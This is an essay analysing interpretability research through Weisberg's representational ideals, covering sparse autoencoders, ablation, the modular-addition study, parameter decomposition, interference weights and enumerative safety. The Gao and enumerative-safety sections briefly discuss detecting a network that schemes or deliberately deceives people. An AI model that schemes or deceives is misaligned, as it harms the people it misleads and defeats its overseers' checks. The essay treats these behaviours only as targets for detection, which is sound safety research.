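# Weisberg's representational ideals and the goals of interpretability research

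## The five ideals, and how to tell which one a research program follows

A representational ideal is a standard for the best possible description of something. It sets what the description would include and how closely it would match its subject. The philosopher of science Michael Weisberg introduced the term to distinguish the ways scientists simplify. Some simplify because they cannot yet do the full calculation, others because they think the missing details are irrelevant. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) traced such differences to the ideals that the scientists follow.

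Interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained neural networks compute and why they behave as they do, also depends on simplification. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can explain the model without leaving out almost all of them. Researchers disagree about what they may leave out, but they seldom describe the disagreement in Weisberg's terms. No published work appears to sort their research programs by all five of the ideals below, so any claim that a program follows one of these ideals needs an argument.

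Philosophers use the word "model" for a simplified description, while engineers use it for the trained system. To avoid confusion, "network" here means the trained neural network under study, "explanation" means the simplified description researchers build of it, and "target" means the system or behaviour an explanation is about.

### Idealization and its rules

Idealization is the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. One assumption behind Boyle's law, a standard example that relates the pressure and volume of a gas, is that gas molecules never collide (Rohwer and Rice 2013, *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*). They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the predictions. Distortion goes beyond leaving things out. The London Tube map, for example, omits detail but also straightens tunnels that rarely run straight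 (Sullivan 2024, *SIDEs*).

The target is partly the modeller's choice. Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, compares two computer simulations of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe, both built to find out why those forests were patchy. The earlier one, by the ecologist Wissel, divides the forest into squares, each of which holds open ground, pioneer trees such as birch, mixed woodland or mature beech. The later one, BEFORE, divides each square into four height layers and adds storms that topple the tallest trees. Neither group of ecologists was trying to capture leaf colour, so it isn't part of the target and leaving it out doesn't count against either simulation.

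Each ideal combines two rules. The inclusion rule determines which properties and causes of the target go into the description, and the fidelity rule determines how accurately and precisely the description must match the target. In a forest simulation, for example, the inclusion rule determines whether to represent tree height at all, and the fidelity rule determines whether four height layers are enough or the heights must be right to the metre.

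Sullivan has already applied the language of ideals and rules to explainable AI. She points out that this use is odd because a network may itself be a simplified picture of the world, such as a picture of which borrowers repay their loans. An explanation of the network is then a simplified picture of another model, and it can be faithful to the network even where the network is wrong about the borrowers.

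Networks also differ from forests in how much of them a researcher can see. Nobody can watch a beech forest for several centuries, whereas anyone with full access to a network can read every weight and rerun the same input as often as they like. Yet researchers still understand little of what they can see. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation of a network compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them. A printout of all the weights omits nothing, but it doesn't compress the observations, so even researchers who want a complete account of a network want something else.

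In Weisberg's account, an ideal has two roles. Its evaluative role is to rank descriptions, including flawed ones. Two forest simulations may both be far from the truth, but an ideal still provides a scale for judging which is better. Its regulative role is to set the direction of research, and it can guide the choice of what to improve next even if nobody expects to reach it.

### The five ideals

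Under the completeness ideal, the best description includes every property and cause of the target and represents each as accurately and precisely as possible. The simplicity ideal is to include as little as possible while still matching the target's behaviour qualitatively. The 1-causal ideal is to include only the primary causes, the ones that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs. Under the maxout ideal, the description's output should be as accurate and precise as possible, and its inner structure doesn't matter. Generality comes in two forms. A description has high a-generality if it fits many actual targets and high p-generality if it fits many possible ones, including targets that nobody has built or observed.

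Simplicity and the 1-causal ideal are easy to confuse because both lead to short descriptions. But the 1-causal ideal requires keeping a primary cause even when a shorter description without it would fit the observed behaviour just as well. Maxout can lead to models that no one would want to read. Weisberg quotes the chemists Roald Hoffmann, Vladimir Minkin and Barry Carpenter, who hold that simpler models have value for understanding but that simplicity may be irrelevant to someone who wants predictability above all else.

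The title of Weisberg's article refers to three kinds of idealization. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a theory to make it computable and intend to remove the distortion later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the core causal factors. In multiple-models idealization, they build several incompatible models because no single one serves all their goals. Completeness is the ideal behind the Galilean kind, and the 1-causal ideal is behind the minimalist kind. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) kept the same three kinds in *Idealization*, a later review of the literature.

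Rohwer and Rice think some modeling doesn't fit any of Weisberg's five ideals very well. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which an infinitely large population of animals competes for a resource and each animal either escalates the fight or backs down. No real population is like that. On their reading, the biologists who devised the game wanted to know whether natural selection on individuals could produce restraint in combat at all, and weren't trying to represent a real population. If Rohwer and Rice are right, an interpretability program might also match none of the five ideals very well, and a test for attributing ideals should allow for that result.

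### Terms from interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its current definitions and methods. A network processes an input by passing lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A feature is a structure in those activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causal, meaning that turning it up or down should change behaviour related to the concept accordingly.

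Features often don't correspond to single neurons, and one neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. The superposition hypothesis would explain this. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For large language models this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

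To pull shared features apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *z* records how strongly each dictionary item is active and *D*(*z*) is the activation rebuilt from those items. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a charge for total activity, which pushes most of the entries in *z* to zero, and λ sets the price. A researcher who raises λ gets shorter descriptions of each activation and, usually, less accurate ones.

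A circuit is a set of network parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Ablation is the usual way to check such claims. The researcher removes or replaces the activity of a part *S*, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the effect:

effect of *S* on input *x* = *M*(output on *x*) − *M*(output on *x* with *S* replaced)

Here *M* is the score the researcher chooses to compute from the output. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activity, or its activity on an altered input. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when all activity outside it is replaced with activity from altered inputs.

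### One small network, five explanations

Suppose that a network's output is 10*a* + 2*b* + 0.1*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are internal parts that can be off (0) or on (1). Someone asks why the output exceeds 5. There are only eight cases:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Output | Exceeds 5? | Exceeds 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
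| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.1 | yes | yes |

A researcher who follows the completeness ideal lists all three parts with their weights and describes how the network computes each one from the input. The list includes part *c*, even though it never changes the output by more than 0.1.

Under the 1-causal ideal, only *a* remains. The output is at least 10 when *a* is on and at most 2.1 when it is off, so *b* and *c* cannot change the answer.

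Now suppose that *a* switches on when a sentence opens with a question word, and that in the test data those sentences, and no others, end with a question mark. "The output is high when there is a question mark" is a short rule that fits every example, so it is acceptable by the simplicity ideal. But it is false as a causal claim, because the question mark has no influence on *a*. Deleting the question mark leaves the output unchanged, while switching *a* off lowers the output to 2.1 or less, whether or not there is a question mark.

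For maxout, the table is good enough because it gives the exact output in every case. By that standard, knowing the formula behind it would not make it any better. But a table for thirty on-off parts would need more than a billion rows, so a researcher with the same ideal would probably train another predictor instead, and its workings might be as obscure as the network's.

The search for p-generality leads to a rule about a whole family of networks. If a network of this form has positive weights, with one above the threshold and the others together below it, its output exceeds the threshold exactly when the part with the large weight is on. The network in the example qualifies, since 10 is more than 5 and 2.1 is less, but the explanation no longer includes the specific weights 10, 2 and 0.1. Judging the rule's a-generality would require counting how many existing networks are built this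 way.

If the question is instead why the output exceeds 11, *a* is no longer enough. The 1-causal explanation has to include *b*, since "*a* is on" gives the wrong answer in two of the eight rows. The complete description already includes *b*, so it needs no revision, and the table of outputs still works. The general rule no longer covers this network, because none of the network's weights exceeds 11, and someone would have to write a new rule about pairs of weights. The question-mark rule might survive as a rough guide if *b* happened to be on for most of the questions in the data. Which causes are primary depends on the question. At a threshold of 12, even *c* becomes a primary cause, because *a* and *b* together give exactly 12, which does not exceed the threshold.

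The choice of score matters as much. On the input where all three parts are on, a researcher can ablate each part in turn by setting it to zero. If *M* is the output, the effects are 10, 2 and 0.1, and there is some reason to include every part. If *M* is 1 when the output exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, the effects are 1, 0 and 0, and only *a* is included. With this second score, the replacement value also matters. If *a* is on for half of all inputs and the researcher replaces it with its average activity, the output is 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, which still exceeds 5, so *a* too seems to have no effect. Researchers who report an ablation result without the score and the replacement value leave out much of what determined it.

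### A working test

Weisberg gives no procedure for deciding which ideal a group of researchers follows, but these four questions, which are not his, can serve as one. What do the researchers call success? What score do they use to rank rival explanations? Which omissions do they treat as defects? What would they use more computing power for?

Stated aims are the easiest evidence to find. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" orientation, whose supporters want to reverse-engineer networks into a transparent theory of their internal algorithms. This sounds like the ideal of completeness. They also describe a "pragmatic" orientation, whose supporters think full understanding is unnecessary and choose tasks likely to help make future systems safe. This aim does not point to any one ideal, because some of those tasks require finding a cause and others require only a good prediction.

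Scores are harder to interpret. Researchers assess sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much of the network's behaviour they recover, so the two kinds of result can't be compared on one scale. A score can also fail to serve its intended ideal, and two of Sullivan's rules help show how. Under "map", an explanation passes if it gives the same output as the network for every input. Under "elimination", the researcher removes whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the network's decision stays the same. The question-mark rule passes map on the test data but fails elimination, at least if one extends elimination from inputs to internal parts, because the explanation treats *a* as irrelevant and the decision flips without it. Researchers who rank explanations only by agreement with the network's outputs are therefore not selecting for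 causes, whatever their stated aim. Ablating everything outside a circuit is much closer to elimination.

Weisberg's essay on validation is more exact than the 2007 article about what counts as a defect in a model. He scores a model by the features it shares with its target and the features it does not, and the scientist's purpose determines which mismatches count. If scientists want a minimal model, with only the main causal factors, the model loses points for including a mechanism that the target lacks, but not for omitting one that the target has. If they want a hyperaccurate model, it loses points for both. He also remarks that it would be wrong to accuse Wissel's simulation of misrepresenting the vertical structure of forests, which it is not meant to represent.

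The same question divides interpretability researchers. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Someone who follows completeness sees the remainder as unfinished work. Someone who follows the 1-causal ideal can accept the gap if the missing parts only adjust details, as *c* does in most versions of the example, but not if they include a backup mechanism that sometimes decides the outcome.

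The question about computing power comes from the contrast between Galilean and minimalist idealization. As Rohwer and Rice explain Weisberg's view, scientists should remove Galilean distortions once better computers and mathematics allow it, but nobody expects them to remove minimalist ones, because minimalist models leave things out on purpose. With a thousand times more computing power, researchers who follow completeness should put the omitted parts back. Those who follow 1-causal would test more candidate causes, though their explanation might end up no longer than before. Those who follow maxout would fit a larger predictor, and those who follow generality would study more networks. The answers are often guesses, so this question is less useful than the others unless researchers have written down their plans or already have the extra computing power and one can see how they used it.

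The answers will sometimes differ. Barez and colleagues list circuit faithfulness among the metrics for the ambitious orientation, and describe it as showing that a circuit is necessary and sufficient to explain a behaviour. A circuit could pass that test for one behaviour while the rest of the network remained unexplained, so the metric is closer to the 1-causal ideal than to the stated aim. A reasonable defence is that supporters propose to start with loose metrics and adopt stricter ones as methods improve.

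The mismatch can be more serious. Sullivan discusses methods meant to tell a rejected loan applicant what to change to get a different decision. Several research groups evaluated such methods by how well people understood the system's decisions, rather than by whether people could act on the advice.

When a program's aim and score differ, the score is better evidence of how researchers choose between the explanations they have now, and the aim is better evidence of where they think they are going. The score can reflect one ideal in the evaluative role while the aim reflects another in the regulative role, and it is more accurate to attribute both to the program than to choose one.

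## Completeness and the aim of full reverse engineering

Full reverse engineering aims to state everything a network computes in a form people can read, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Its ideal appears to be completeness, though it is unclear what a complete description would add, since every number in the network is already recorded.

### What completeness requires

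Weisberg's inclusion rule for completeness requires a description to include every property of the target and anything outside the target that gives rise to those properties. The description's structure must also reflect the causal and structural relations inside the target. The fidelity rule requires arbitrarily high accuracy and precision for all of this. A complete description of a beech forest would therefore include every leaf, as well as the climate that brings the storms.

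No ecologist will write that description, and Weisberg doesn't expect one to. He compares the role of completeness to that of Kant's regulative ideals. Scientists who adopt it know they should keep adding detail, complexity and precision. This guidance is useful only if there is something left to add, which may not be true of neural networks.

### The argument that the weights are already complete

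The doubt can be put as an argument:

1. A description satisfies the completeness ideal if it gives every property and cause of its target with maximum accuracy and precision.
2. The target is the computation that a trained network performs.
3. The network's architecture and weights settle that computation entirely. Given an input, every activation and every output follows by arithmetic.
4. Anyone with the weights file and the architecture has all of this exactly, with no measurement error.
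5. So the file and the architecture together are a complete description, and they exist before any interpretability research begins.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept something close to premises 3 and 4. They borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out the algorithm. They think people already know essentially everything there is to know formally about a network at the level of implementation. They also point out that any output has a "straightforward explanation", a trace of the whole computation on that input, which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. But they think this is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

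The argument's weak point is the step from what the weights determine to what a description provides. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but the answer isn't written in the rulebook. Similarly, the weights determine whether a network has a direction for the colour blue, but the file of weights doesn't list one. A defender of the argument could reply that a description already contains whatever follows from it, even if nobody has worked it out. That reply has some force against the demand to include every property, but less against the demand about structure. If a direction for "blue" helps to activate a later direction for "sky", a list of numbers sorted by layer does not reflect that relation in its own structure.

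Premise 2 is also too narrow. Weisberg's rule covers causes outside the target, and for a network these include the training data that determined its weights. The file contains neither those data nor any information about which inputs the network will receive in use. Without the data, nobody can tell which connections are useful.

The argument therefore succeeds if the target is the arithmetic alone, but not if it also includes features, the relations between them and the causes that produced them. Anyone who wants to treat full reverse engineering as a pursuit of completeness has to choose the broader target.

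### Whether readability belongs to the ideal

A shorter reply to the argument is that researchers want a complete account that people can read, and nobody can read a weights file. Researchers surely do want that, but Weisberg doesn't mention a reader in either of his rules. Hubert and Malfatti make a similar distinction in *Towards Ideal Understanding*. They propose five necessary conditions for understanding a phenomenon to the highest conceivable extent, and sufficient representational accuracy and intelligibility are two separate conditions on that list.

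Suppose someone produced a correct account of every feature in a large language model and every interaction between features, and it ran to ten billion pages. The account would nearly meet the completeness ideal but fall short of the source-code standard, which also requires it to be readable. Beyond a certain length, readability conflicts with completeness, because each added detail makes the account more complete but harder to read.

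Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, roughly, that the length of a readable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network. This excludes the weights file, which grows in proportion to that number. It also makes success depend on the network, because a network with no regularities to exploit would have no short and complete description. They call the hope that this won't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the network's behaviour, and in the weak version most of it. They offer no argument for either version. Even the strong version is limited to what is important, whereas completeness has no such limit.

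Some of what people call readability is a choice about which level to describe. An account in terms of features and algorithms is easier to follow than one in terms of individual weights, but a researcher can prefer it because features and algorithms are what they want to explain. Such an account can still be complete at that level. It becomes less complete if the researcher leaves out a feature to save the reader time.

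### A causal chain without gaps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful*, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's. Agreement on the final output is a weaker condition, which they call behavioural faithfulness. They also require a mechanistic explanation to follow a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "Metal rods expand when heated" fails this requirement because it cites a law and skips the mechanism, while an explanation that starts with the atoms vibrating more vigorously meets it by showing that they therefore move further apart on average.

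This demand requires a gapless chain of steps through a mechanism, but it doesn't require a researcher to describe side computations that make no difference to the behaviour on the chosen inputs. The straightforward explanation meets it easily, since a full trace gets every activation exactly right and skips no step. A separate requirement, that explanations compress what they explain, rules out the full trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the useful signal, but Weisberg's fidelity rule makes no exception for noise.

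### Modular addition

Their example of an explanation that meets the standard comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind large language models. The network performed modular addition, adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized those pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed change called grokking.

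The algorithm they found treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. The network turns *a* and *b* into sines and cosines of angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combines them using standard identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, each candidate answer *c* gets a score close to a weighted sum, over a few values of *k*, of

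cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single *k*, the closest wrong answer would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores high for one of them tends to score low for another.

Nanda and colleagues found that a formula of this form explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. The activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons closely followed simple curves built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing that activity with the curves raised the loss (the measure of prediction error used in training) by only 3 percent, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously worsened the network's performance, while deleting everything except the five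 lowered the loss by 70 percent, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

That last number supports the algorithm but poses a problem for completeness, because the network worked better without something the explanation had left out. Under the completeness ideal, the explanation should cover that part too, since it is a property of the target like any other. Nanda and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that they had found the real mechanism, which makes sense if the target is the method of addition rather than everything the network does. Two smaller gaps were that their curves left out 79 neurons, and that fitting a curve to a neuron's activity doesn't show how the weights produce it. Later work on compact proofs tries to close the second gap.

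It is still one of the most complete accounts of any trained network. But the task was tiny and its mathematics was familiar, so researchers could recognize the algorithm. Few people could say in advance which algorithms to look for in a language model.

### Splitting the weights into parts that add up

Parameter decomposition, which researchers have developed since 2025, starts from the weights and rules out any remainder in advance. The original method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, writes the network's full set of weights θ as a sum of components:

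θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, summarize its criteria. The components should be faithful, meaning that they sum to the original weights, and minimal, meaning that only a few are active on any given input. Each should also be simple, spanning as few weight matrices and as few independent directions as possible.

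Only the faithfulness criterion expresses completeness, and it does little to select a decomposition. Take a layer with the weights

| | from input 1 | from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| to output 2 | 1 | 3 |

One faithful decomposition has a single component, the whole table. Another has four, one per number. A third splits the table into one component with 2 in every cell and another with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. In each case, the components add up exactly to the table. Suppose the two inputs are always either equal or opposite. When they are equal, the component with the 2s produces the whole output and the other contributes zero. When they are opposite, the other component produces the whole output. The third decomposition is therefore better on minimality than the four separate numbers, which are all active on every nonzero input. It is also better on simplicity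 than the undivided table, because each component deals with only one direction. If both inputs varied freely, its advantage on minimality would mostly disappear, so the choice of decomposition depends on which inputs occur, and the weights don't contain that information.

The faithfulness criterion is therefore close to a restatement of the weights-are-complete argument. It is trivial to satisfy, so researchers choose among decompositions according to their preferences about description length. The criterion does prevent them from shortening the description by discarding weights. A later method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, still requires the pieces to sum to the original weights, but it uses smaller pieces and estimates how much each one matters by ablating pieces at random. Follow-up work has extended to small transformers, including GPT-2.

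A sum of components may itself be the wrong form. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension to hold them. It can store one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each doubling had its own component, the two would sum to 4 rather than 2. Here one can sensibly call the shared weight a single component, but they think that is less natural when features share their weights only partly and need different values, which they expect in more complicated arrangements.

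### Interference weights

The note by Olah and colleagues at Anthropic is mainly about a different consequence of superposition. When features share neurons, the connections between features have to share weights. A researcher who has found the right features can multiply out the network's matrices to get a *virtual weight* for each pair, which is the strength with which one feature directly affects another. Many of these virtual weights, called interference weights, have no function and exist only because the features share neurons.

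Even a small network can have many misleading connections. Suppose a network must store five features in two dimensions and then read each one back unchanged. Ideally, its table of virtual weights would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. But in two dimensions, the features can at best spread out like the corners of a regular pentagon, so the 20 entries that should be 0 are instead 0.31 for neighbouring features and −0.81 for distant ones. The network can still give roughly the right output, because a later step sets negative values to zero and a subtracted constant can cancel the 0.31s, but anyone reading the table would find 20 connections that seem meaningful.

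Olah and colleagues trained a less tidy toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and found that useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so researchers could not separate them just by ignoring small weights. One principled way to separate them is to ablate each weight and see whether the loss goes up, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic was already training dictionaries with tens of millions of features in 2025, and the researchers worried that they would eventually need billions.

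In the note, Olah and colleagues think it quite likely, though they aren't fully convinced, that researchers concerned with alignment can ignore interference weights, which are essentially noise. But the weights are real connections in the trained network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that lead a network into gross errors. Olah and colleagues suggest that whether the weights can be ignored may be "the pivotal question" for global analysis, meaning an account of a network that holds across inputs. Such an account might be short enough to read if it can leave out the noise, but otherwise it has to include an enormous number of connections that follow no design. Their team had turned to explaining single prompts largely to avoid this problem.

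Completeness requires researchers to include the supposed noise in their description of a network. If they leave it out permanently, they are describing a tidier network that training might have produced with more capacity, instead of the one that exists. They may have good reasons to do so, but it departs from the ideal. Philosophers might ask whether researchers must de-idealize, or restore the omitted parts, before relying on the tidier picture. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the standard account of de-idealization is itself too idealized, and they allow other checks besides fully reversing the idealization. Measuring how much worse a network predicts after researchers remove the supposed noise could plausibly be one such check.

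### A tiny language model

Turner and colleagues made that measurement in 2026. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights on English text and code. The transformer has no normalization step, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder, a second network that predicts the neurons' joint output using 4,096 features. Then they wrote out a separate virtual weight for each direct link between tokens (the word fragments the network reads), positions, features and outputs. Apart from the transcoder's errors, the expanded network computes exactly what the original does. Making the connections explicit lengthened the description to about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the original number.

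They scored virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the network's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the data of Var*ₚ*(*a*)

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the network's own probabilities *p*. A weight that adds the same amount to every score has zero effectiveness, since it doesn't change the probabilities. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated, and it is negative for a harmful weight.

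In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the network has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only do harm. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were also helpful.

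Across the whole network, removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. These increases are small, since the original network finished training at a loss of about 3.33. But the remaining weights are still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. The researchers estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take 2.43 percent of the 331 million virtual weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the size of the original network.

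Turner and colleagues mostly blame their choice of parts. A description in terms of languages or parts of speech, for example, might need far fewer connections than one in terms of individual tokens. They may be right, but they haven't found such a description, even for a one-layer network whose inputs and outputs needed no interpretation. The result counts against the hope that removing the noise would by itself leave a short description.

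Their scoring also shows how far the work is from pure completeness. They hope to read a network as people read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context, which sounds like completeness. But they treat a harmful weight as something to remove, and they judge harm by the training data. The weight from "IN" to "utions" might matter on an input unlike anything in training, so someone worried about deliberate attacks would have reason to keep it.

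### Gao's case for the ambitious aim

By late 2025 some researchers had given up on full understanding as a practical goal. Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defines it as fully understanding how neural networks work, and concedes that this might not be possible.

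Gao's first argument compares two ways of finding bugs in software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the cause, or use a debugger and discover several false assumptions at once. He thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a network is scheming. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who know why the method works are more likely to foresee the failure.

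He answers the charge that "full understanding" is too vague to pursue by arguing that progress is measurable. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones simulated from their explanations of its features and see whether performance drops. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He admits that neither test is conclusive and that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests so far.

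His criticisms fit the ideal of completeness well. He complains that a well-known circuit from 2022 doesn't attempt to explain the network's layers of neurons, and he hopes that better methods will lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a whole language model. He also praises newer circuits for being orders of magnitude simpler, but simplicity is a different virtue from completeness.

A commenter on the post thought the goal was unattainable however one reads it. If it means that a person can answer any question about a network unaided, the network contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. If the person can take a long time over each question and consider only the relevant detail, a reliable answer still requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it. If the goal is only well-supported but fallible answers, the commenter saw little reason to call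 the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Experiments give some support to the worry about hidden structure, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers ablate one.

Weisberg's regulative role answers part of this. The commenter doubted the goal but liked most of the research that Gao wants done toward it. Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, has instead proposed a pragmatic approach, which *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes as tying research to safety tasks with measurable results. The evaluative role is harder to defend. An ideal should rank imperfect explanations, but a test can't do that if every method scores zero on it. The weaker tests that Gao accepts in the meantime do rank circuits, but they give researchers little reason to explain the rest of the network.

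## Enumerative safety: completeness as a list of features

Enumerative safety is the proposal to list every feature in a network and check that none of them is dangerous. It requires less than full reverse engineering, because a list can name a feature without explaining how the network computes it. Its supporters still hope to use the list to make a claim about everything the network could do, including on inputs nobody has tried.

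### The argument for listing features

Anthropic researchers sketched the idea in 2022, in a paper on superposition in toy networks. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described it as a "north star" for his group's research. He also called it vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

Olah wants to be able to say that a network will never lie, or never manipulate people. Researchers in machine learning usually measure something else, the average performance over typical inputs. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the network deliberately deceives someone on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The usual kind of claim is then

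average of *h*(*x*) over typical inputs ≤ some small number

while the claim that Olah wants is

*h*(*x*) = 0 for every possible input *x*

A network that deceives people on one input in a billion does almost perfectly by the first standard but fails the second. Testing alone can't show that a large language model meets the second standard, since nobody can run every input. Olah thinks the problem might be slightly easier if only deliberate failures matter, but says it is very unclear how to capture that restriction.

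Features might help because there are far fewer of them than there are possible states of the network. If 300 features can each be on or off, they have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. A researcher who could judge the features one at a time would need only 300 judgements. Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Everything the network does is built from its features.
2. Researchers can list all of the features.
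3. They can tell whether each feature is safe.
4. Safe features produce safe behaviour in any combination.
5. So if every feature on the list is safe, the network behaves safely on every input, however unfamiliar.

Neither Olah nor *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) spells out these steps, and the paper's own argument is more careful. It points out that proving there is no "deceptive behaviour" feature isn't quite the right goal, because a network that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. Without some representation of deceit, it could hardly summarize a novel about a swindler. The paper suggests a subtler claim, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. But to show that, researchers have to trace the circuits as well, which moves the proposal back toward full reverse engineering.

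### A total inclusion rule with a modest fidelity rule

In Weisberg's terms, the inclusion rule here requires the list to contain every feature, but the list can leave out the exact weights, the training data and perhaps how the network computes each feature. The fidelity rule can be modest, since a label such as "Arabic text" may be enough if the only question is whether the feature is dangerous.

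Enumerative safety is a selective version of the completeness ideal. Its list of features is like a botanist's species list for a beech forest, which can be complete without recording the height of any tree.

The fidelity rule can't be too lax, though. If a dictionary has 34 million entries and 99.9 percent of the labels are right, 34,000 are wrong. A dangerous feature with a harmless label undermines the argument as much as one missing from the list. How accurate a label must be depends on how similar the dangerous features are to harmless ones, which nobody knows before examining them.

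### One missing feature

In most sciences, an omission matters roughly in proportion to its effect. If a forest simulation leaves out a rare beetle that kills one tree in a million, its predictions get very slightly worse, and ecologists can still use it to explain why the forest is patchy. But when a list of features is meant to show that nothing dangerous exists, a single omission can make the conclusion false, and researchers can't dismiss the omission as unimportant without first finding the missing feature and examining it.

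Weisberg's ideals don't include a worst-case guarantee, because they don't specify which claims a description has to support. Two lists that each contain 99.9 percent of a network's features would rank about equally under completeness. If only one of them contains the dangerous feature, the difference matters greatly to a safety team, but the team can't tell which list it has. Researchers add the guarantee as a separate aim, which is why they need such a complete list.

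An incomplete list can still help researchers find a dangerous feature, but if the list contains none, they can't conclude that none exists. Most of the evidence below seems to support using lists to find dangerous features more than using them to rule such features out.

### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

In 2024 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its language models. The autoencoder had 34 million dictionary entries, far more than anyone could inspect by hand, but Anthropic's researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. They thought so partly because the model could output facts for which they had found no feature.

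A dictionary also fails to reproduce some of the activity it is supposed to describe. Researchers can test this by replacing a network's activations at one layer with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the network still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the result usually performed like a network trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. That estimate was for one sparse autoencoder at one layer, and studying circuits requires inserting several. The figures apply to 2024 methods and are extrapolated from scaling curves, which is hard to do accurately.

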